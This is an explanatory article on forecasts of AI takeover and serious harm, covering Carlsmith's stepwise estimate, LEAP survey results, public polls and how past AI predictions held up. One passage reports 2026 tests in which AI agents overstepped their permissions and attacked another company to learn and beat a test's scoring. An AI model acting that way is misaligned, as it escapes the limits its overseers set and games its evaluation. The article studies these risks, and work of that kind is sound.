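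In October, Cybernews polled a broader group of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech reports that 30.4% found it highly plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% ruled it out. Some respondents (26.2%) thought that AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

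This is one of the few polls to attach a short deadline to the danger, but someone who thinks there is only a 3% chance of disaster could reasonably call it "plausible". Calling AI "a major risk" is also much weaker than predicting a takeover. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The poll also took place weeks after a series of alarming news stories about AI. Nearly half of respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

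### Carlsmith's calculation

A forecaster can also split a takeover into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. To estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
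|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
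| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The result is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The total is very sensitive to small changes in the figures. It doubles if each of the first five rises by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%. Reviewers used the same steps and got totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

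Critics also object to the method. People who divide an event into many steps tend to hedge on each one, and multiplying several cautious numbers gives a small result. The steps may also be less independent than they look. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite efforts to prevent it, those efforts must have been failing, which would make the next step more likely than it seems in advance.

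Still, the calculation shows where people disagree. Since 2021 many forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI closer, which makes the first step more likely. But even if that step were certain, Carlsmith's original total would rise only to about 8%. The larger disagreements are over whether people can build systems that don't seek power, and whether they could stop ones that do.

### From a capability date to a chance by year

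Carlsmith calculates a probability for a single deadline. To get a probability for each year, a forecaster needs a range of dates when AI might become able to escape human control, the lag before it has an opportunity to do so, and the chance that control fails.

Some published forecasts cover part of this question. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. That estimate is about how long workplaces take to adopt AI. The delay before a capable AI becomes dangerous could be much shorter, because AI companies use their own systems before anyone else does.

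The calculation is

P(takeover by year *t*) = *f* × Σ *c*(*s*) × *L*(*t* − *s*)

Here *c*(*s*) is the chance that the ability arrives in year *s*, *L* is the chance that the lag is no longer than the time left until year *t*, and *f* is the chance that control fails once AI has both the ability and the opportunity. The sum runs over every year up to *t*.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that AI gets the opportunity as soon as it has the ability, and a 50% chance that it takes another ten years. The last two columns show her result for two estimates of how likely control is to fail.

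| By the end of | AI has the ability | AI also has the opportunity | Takeover, if *f* is 10% | Takeover, if *f* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 2035 | 40% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| 2040 | 55% | 37.5% | 3.8% | 15% |
| 2045 | 65% | 52.5% | 5.3% | 21% |
| 2050 | 75% | 65% | 6.5% | 26% |

For 2040, Nadia adds half of 55%, for the cases with no lag, to half of 20%, for the cases where the ability arrived by 2030 and the opportunity came ten years later. The total is 37.5%, and a tenth of that is about 3.8%.

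If she shifts all her dates for AI gaining the ability five years later, her estimated chance of a takeover by 2030 drops from 1% to zero, but her estimate for 2050 drops only from 6.5% to 5.3%. The timing of that ability therefore matters a lot for forecasts of the next few years, while forecasts for the middle of the century depend more on whether people can keep control.

The table also simplifies by using the same *f* for every year. If the ability arrives early, researchers will have had less time to work on alignment, so control may be more likely to fail. In that case, the figures in the early rows are too low compared with the later ones.

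### The case against these forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, argued in September 2026 that forecasters have no special knowledge about an AI catastrophe. Their earlier *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) makes the case at greater length. They argue that a trustworthy probability comes either from counting similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or from a well-tested theory, like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody can do either for an AI takeover, so forecasters have only personal judgement, which can look more exact than it is when expressed as a number.

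A good track record doesn't solve this problem, because skill at predicting frequent events, such as elections, may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute scores its expert panel, LEAP, as events unfold, according to a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, but a score for the panel's catastrophe forecasts would come too late to be useful.

Christiano agrees with much of this, since he says he has no model and no comparable events. But while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers, Christiano concludes that nobody can rule out a high risk and that people should act now. The objection is a strong reason not to quote 15% as if someone had measured it, but a much weaker reason to feel safe, because a sceptic's 0.1% has no better foundation.

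Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, forecasts that extend these models' recent progress are based on the wrong technology. But a system might escape control without matching people at everything, so this limit alone would not remove the danger.

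LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can design AI systems whose goals keep them under control. Hinton would presumably reply, as he said when introducing Christiano, that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". That is compatible with LeCun's claim about intelligence, since a very intelligent machine might have no wish for power and no particular wish to obey. They disagree about whether engineers will manage to give it the right goals.

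Other sceptics doubt the early dates. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Freedom Bunker reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang called a 10% figure from Hinton "not grounded on science". Huang, too, has an interest in the question, because Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on.

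Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed, or they may be caught up in their employers' expectations, and the interviews can't show which.

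### What each side makes of the 2026 incidents

In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside the permissions their developers had given them. Both sides in the debate accept this but draw different conclusions from it.

Christiano thinks the most serious case followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, only two major escalations were missing: the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they didn't aim to take over completely. He told BetaKit that such events had done only "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems behaving the same way could do irreversible harm.

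The same facts also fit a less alarming interpretation. SMARTmania reports that the agents in that case attacked another company mainly to find out how a test would score them and to beat it. Trying to get a better score is far from seeking power. Someone who shares Marcus's view could treat the incidents as serious security failures, to be fixed with better barriers and closer monitoring, without expecting anything like extinction.

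The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal their makers didn't intend and that companies sometimes give them the opportunity to do so. They are weaker evidence about whether people could regain control from a far more capable system, which the short estimates depend on.

New evidence may not quickly narrow the disagreement between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together. The sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at about 20%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

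They disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a broader set of harms from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement, then, was about how soon AI could do serious harm and how bad it would be.

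## How public estimates compare with expert ones

The main surveys of public AI forecasts cover when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to do serious harm, but not when it might escape human control. In polls about AGI or superintelligence, roughly half of people expect it within two to five years, much sooner than most experts do. But when asked about specific developments that can later be measured, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do.

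### Who answers LEAP's questions

The fairest comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute set it up. The first three surveys drew 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Another 60 panelists are superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

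The public panel has about 1,400 members, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weight the members' answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party to match the US population. Weighting can't correct for other differences, and the members are probably more careful than the average poll respondent.

Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions and usually shows respondents the current value of what they are forecasting. On each of the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. LEAP also rewards accuracy, using scoring formulas under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

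People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those LEAP invited. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people with ties to effective altruism and more to lab staff, and the results barely changed.

In those first waves, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. Later waves mostly show the same pattern:

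| What LEAP asked in later waves | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI has an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

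The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), is an exception, because the public gave a slightly earlier date than either of the other groups.

### Long tasks and AGI

The first two rows come from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Both questions use a measure from the testing organisation METR called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

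All three groups expected that figure to at least double by the end of 2026, so they hardly disagreed about the near future. Going from three hours to eight takes only about 1.4 more doublings. At the pace the public forecast for 2026, AI would reach eight hours in late 2027, yet the public's median date was 2037. Experts' forecasts implied a smaller slowdown, with AI going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030.

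These are medians of separate answers, so they may not describe any one person. But either the public expected progress to slow drastically after 2026 or, as seems more likely, many people answered the two questions without comparing them. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

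Wave 8 also covered AGI, under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public.

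Both years are conditional dates, so they are earlier than the years by which AGI has an overall 50% chance of arriving. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and their estimate would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

LEAP can also follow the same people over time, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In Waves 1 and 8, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with both groups grew.

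The public expects less of AI than experts do, but it is no calmer about it. Only 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

### Forecasts of serious harm

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt more directly with danger. Participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the public's estimate was little more than half the experts' estimate.

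Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event ever happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62% estimate, this implies that they see roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035.

An event can meet this threshold without any AI turning against its makers. For example, a simple mistake by an AI system running a power grid could cause enough deaths. The causes forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. They named military systems next most often, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

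Wave 9 also covered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Experts gave separate estimates for a slow and a rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

| AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
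|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the figure for 2030 is more than twelve times higher under rapid progress.

This measure also differs from takeover risk, because it includes deaths from human misuse of AI and excludes takeovers that leave people alive but powerless. The estimates still show that experts think the danger depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

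### The dispute over a LEAP question

The obvious way to combine the two columns into one forecast is to weight each by how likely that kind of future is. LEAP's first wave seemed to supply those weights. In the original edition of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

LEAP, however, described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), by the pseudonymous critic titotal, shows that this is different from asking how likely each scenario is, and that the two questions have different answers.

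Suppose Tom thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. He expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. His best forecast of the panel's vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, which rewards people for forecasting the average outcome. Tom should therefore answer 36%, although he believes 23%. By the same calculation, someone who shares Tom's opinion of the panel and answers 23% believes there is only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

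The rapid-progress scenario alone would add 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it had a 23% chance of happening, but only 0.4 points if it had a 4% chance.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The new wording is accurate, but nobody knows how many respondents understood the question. The question came with more than three pages of description, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

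People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so the institute sensibly asked for a forecast of a vote, which can be scored for accuracy when an opinion can't. One of the researchers also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that the error doesn't undermine the report as a whole, and suggests asking for both the probability and the vote.

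Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected no further progress had no lower option to choose. Seeing three ambitious scenarios might also make such progress seem normal, an effect called anchoring.

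A member of the LEAP team replied that the slow option covers anything slower too, because respondents only had to pick the closest match. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Responding to a similar defence, Bouchard made the fair point that nobody can measure the effect of a wording without testing a second wording.

The AGI question in Wave 8 has a milder form of the first problem. It did ask for a probability, but it was the probability that most panelists would agree AGI exists. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2045, and that colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2050. The question about eight-hour tasks avoids this problem because METR measures the result.

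### Polls in which the public is earlier

In early 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI researchers, robotics researchers and non-experts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which covers most human professions and not every task. The non-experts expected it decades sooner:

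| Median year by which the chance of HLMI reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts also thought more jobs were at risk of automation. When Walsh asked which of 70 occupations were at risk within two decades, they picked 36.5 on average, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29.0 for the robotics researchers. Respondents who expected HLMI sooner tended to pick more occupations.

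Walsh's non-experts were readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes writing by academics, rather than a sample of the public. They had followed a link in an article about an AI program beating top poker players, which also described a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take. They had therefore just seen an example of rapid progress and a reason to worry about it. They were also unusually well educated, as 85% of the site's readers had a degree.

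The latest dates in the table are less exact than they look. Respondents chose from a list that ran from 2025 to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". Nobody could choose 2109 or 2118, so those medians depend on how Walsh handled answers beyond 2100.

Experts' estimates have become much earlier since then. AI Impacts' median date for a harder milestone was also 2061 in 2016 and is now 2042. If Walsh's readers had kept their estimate of 2039, the change in expert estimates alone would have closed most of the gap.

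More recent polls of Americans give even earlier dates. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to non-human minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey with a nationally representative US sample. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey's first three waves ran in 2021 and 2023. Counting from 2023, the dates would be 2025 for AGI and 2028 for the other two.

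A US poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found much the same. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute calls the first group a majority, although it is just under half.

In the same poll, two thirds of adults put the chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more if companies developed it without proper safeguards. LEAP's public panel gave only a 35% chance of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The two results are compatible because the poll told people to imagine that the safeguards were missing. But a campaigner could cite the first figure and a sceptic the second, and both could truthfully call it a public estimate.

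### Why the answers differ

The clearest pattern is that public estimates vary with what the surveys ask about. In the national polls, people gave early dates for broad labels such as AGI and superintelligence. In LEAP, the public mostly gave later dates than experts for narrow results, such as a success rate on software tasks. Even when a survey briefly defines a label, people have to fill in the details themselves. Someone who has had a good conversation with a chatbot about cooking, tax and poetry might reasonably think that general intelligence is two years away, but could still doubt that AI will soon finish a full day's programming without help.

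The AIMS results fit this explanation. The median respondent expected human-level AI and superintelligence in the same number of years, although superintelligence would be a much greater achievement. Many respondents probably didn't distinguish sharply between the two. AI researchers generally do, and most of them doubt that vastly superhuman AI would arrive within two years of HLMI.

The figures that surveys give respondents may also explain some of the difference. When LEAP asked about working hours, it told respondents that AI was currently assisting with 2% of them. The public forecast 10%, much closer to that figure than the experts' 18%. People often adjust too little from a figure they are given, and those who know less about a subject have less reason to move far from it. When a poll gives no current value, they have only their general impression, which in recent years has come from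 a stream of news about breakthroughs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference between public and expert estimates. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

Familiarity with AI probably affects people's estimates, but it doesn't make them expect everything sooner. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that experts rated most predictions about AI as more likely than the public did. But the experts' ratings also varied more, and they rated some developments as much less likely than the public did, so they seemed to judge each prediction separately. According to the study, experts usually forecast only slightly better than other people, so their dates aren't necessarily right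 where they differ from the public's.

Survey results can depend as much on who chooses to respond as on what respondents know. The March 2026 event at Harvard University is an extreme example. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Soares and another researcher reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

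The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70% during the evening. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most after the talk. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one. Two people are too few to show that expertise made the audience more sceptical. But newcomers and experts had given similar estimates before the talk, so familiarity with the subject alone can't explain why the whole audience was so worried when it arrived.

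The wording pushed the estimates up somewhat. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which AI Impacts doesn't ask researchers to assume. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing their own number, and someone with no firm opinion might easily have picked the middle range, 40% to 60%.

Another question from the same event shows the effect of the audience more clearly, because other surveys had used identical wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed. In a 2023 national poll of US voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did.

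## How well earlier forecasts have held up

AI experts have a poor record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive and a mixed record on smaller milestones. Some of the field's founders expected much faster progress than occurred, while several panels that made forecasts in 2022 or later underestimated progress. Experts were more accurate than skilled generalists on several recent questions about AI, but both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

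### Herbert Simon and the 95 predictions

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He was wrong even though he and his colleague Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs. In a 1957 lecture they had already claimed that "machines that think, that learn, and that create" existed. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes how much change such well-informed people expected within about ten years.

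One famous failure doesn't show that experts in general forecast badly. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a much larger record of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

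Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If a prediction was about superintelligence or an AI slightly below human level, he used its date unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", so someone else would have produced a somewhat different list.

The predicted dates for AI's arrival were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction, made in 34 of 95 cases, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. A common explanation is that a date this far off makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't be tested until after their career ends. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's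 expected death.

The clustering doesn't prove that forecasters are biased, though it looks bad for them. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date 20 years ahead, whether they make the forecast in 1970 or 2010. That person is consistent but has no information about which year it will arrive.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could only have failed by then if it named an early date, which weakens the comparison.

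### The error in the expert comparison

The paper claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of the 62 predictions it attributed to experts, 34% were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the other 33.

Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had identified experts by a column that showed how each person arrived at a prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons, and apparently also non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who offered an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had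 coded the data.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the dataset by the predictors' actual backgrounds:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI predicted the earliest dates for it, as one would expect from self-selection. We can't tell from the table which group is right, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast no better than other people, but it adds no evidence that they forecast better.

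Armstrong and Sotala's other argument rests on studies of expert judgement rather than on the spreadsheet. These studies find that people become good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Human-level AI can arrive only once, and nobody forecasting it has had feedback. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again judged experts unreliable on AI dates in a 2014 follow-up based on case studies, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They also concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

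### Milestones that came early and late

Forecasts of smaller steps are easier to check. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded their answers. By his count, six milestones came sooner than the median forecast and six came later. The researchers had predicted 2023 for the history essay, which was right.

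AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, and this time the forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had already reached that level in 2019.

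These counts are rough. Alexander counts two milestones as reached in his list for the 2016 survey but as still open in his list for 2022. If they were still open, only four milestones arrived earlier than the 2016 panel forecast, and that panel looks slightly too optimistic. The conclusion about the 2022 panel would be the same either way.

Oddly, researchers became worse at forecasting as the field advanced. Alexander suspects that many of them turn difficulty into a standard number of years, whatever the current year is: about three for something that sounds easy, five to ten for something harder, and about 50 for something very hard. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It wouldn't have moved if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they had always thought the milestone was the same number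 of years away.

If he's right, the 2016 panel's accuracy was partly luck. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated very little (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone, but it still hadn't done so when Alexander checked.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 2051, but those surveyed in 2022 expected it by 2027. The later forecast was probably much closer, since AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

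### Experts against superforecasters

The Olympiad was also one of the questions in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters did worse than the experts:

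| Result that came true | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is some of the best evidence that knowing the field helps, but it could also be explained by specialists expecting more from technology in general. Such optimism helped on AI but made experts less accurate than superforecasters on the tournament's climate questions. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. Over all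 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster couldn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

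Experts have continued to underestimate benchmark scores. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the leap in ability was smaller than it looks from the scores.

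### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expect human-level AI soon might be better at short-term forecasts, or they might just be excitable. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, can be used to test these explanations. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results.

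| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
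| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially compared with those from the tournament, though these forecasters had to look only a year ahead. Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate. Many gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

Epoch AI lists humans losing control of AI among the survey's topics, but the closest question was much narrower: whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for "model autonomy" from low to medium. The rating covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The forecasters correctly predicted a company's judgement of what its models could do, which is very different from predicting that a model would escape.

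The most detailed forecast that anyone has checked is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates programming and then develops into superintelligence over the course of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares progress on several measures with the scenario and estimates that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

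Some of the scenario's predictions held up well. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was poor. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%.

The overall grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category. The grade for METR's time horizons depends on which forecast one compares progress against. Progress was slightly faster than in the model behind the scenario, but only 66% as fast as on the graph published with the scenario, because that graph contained an error.

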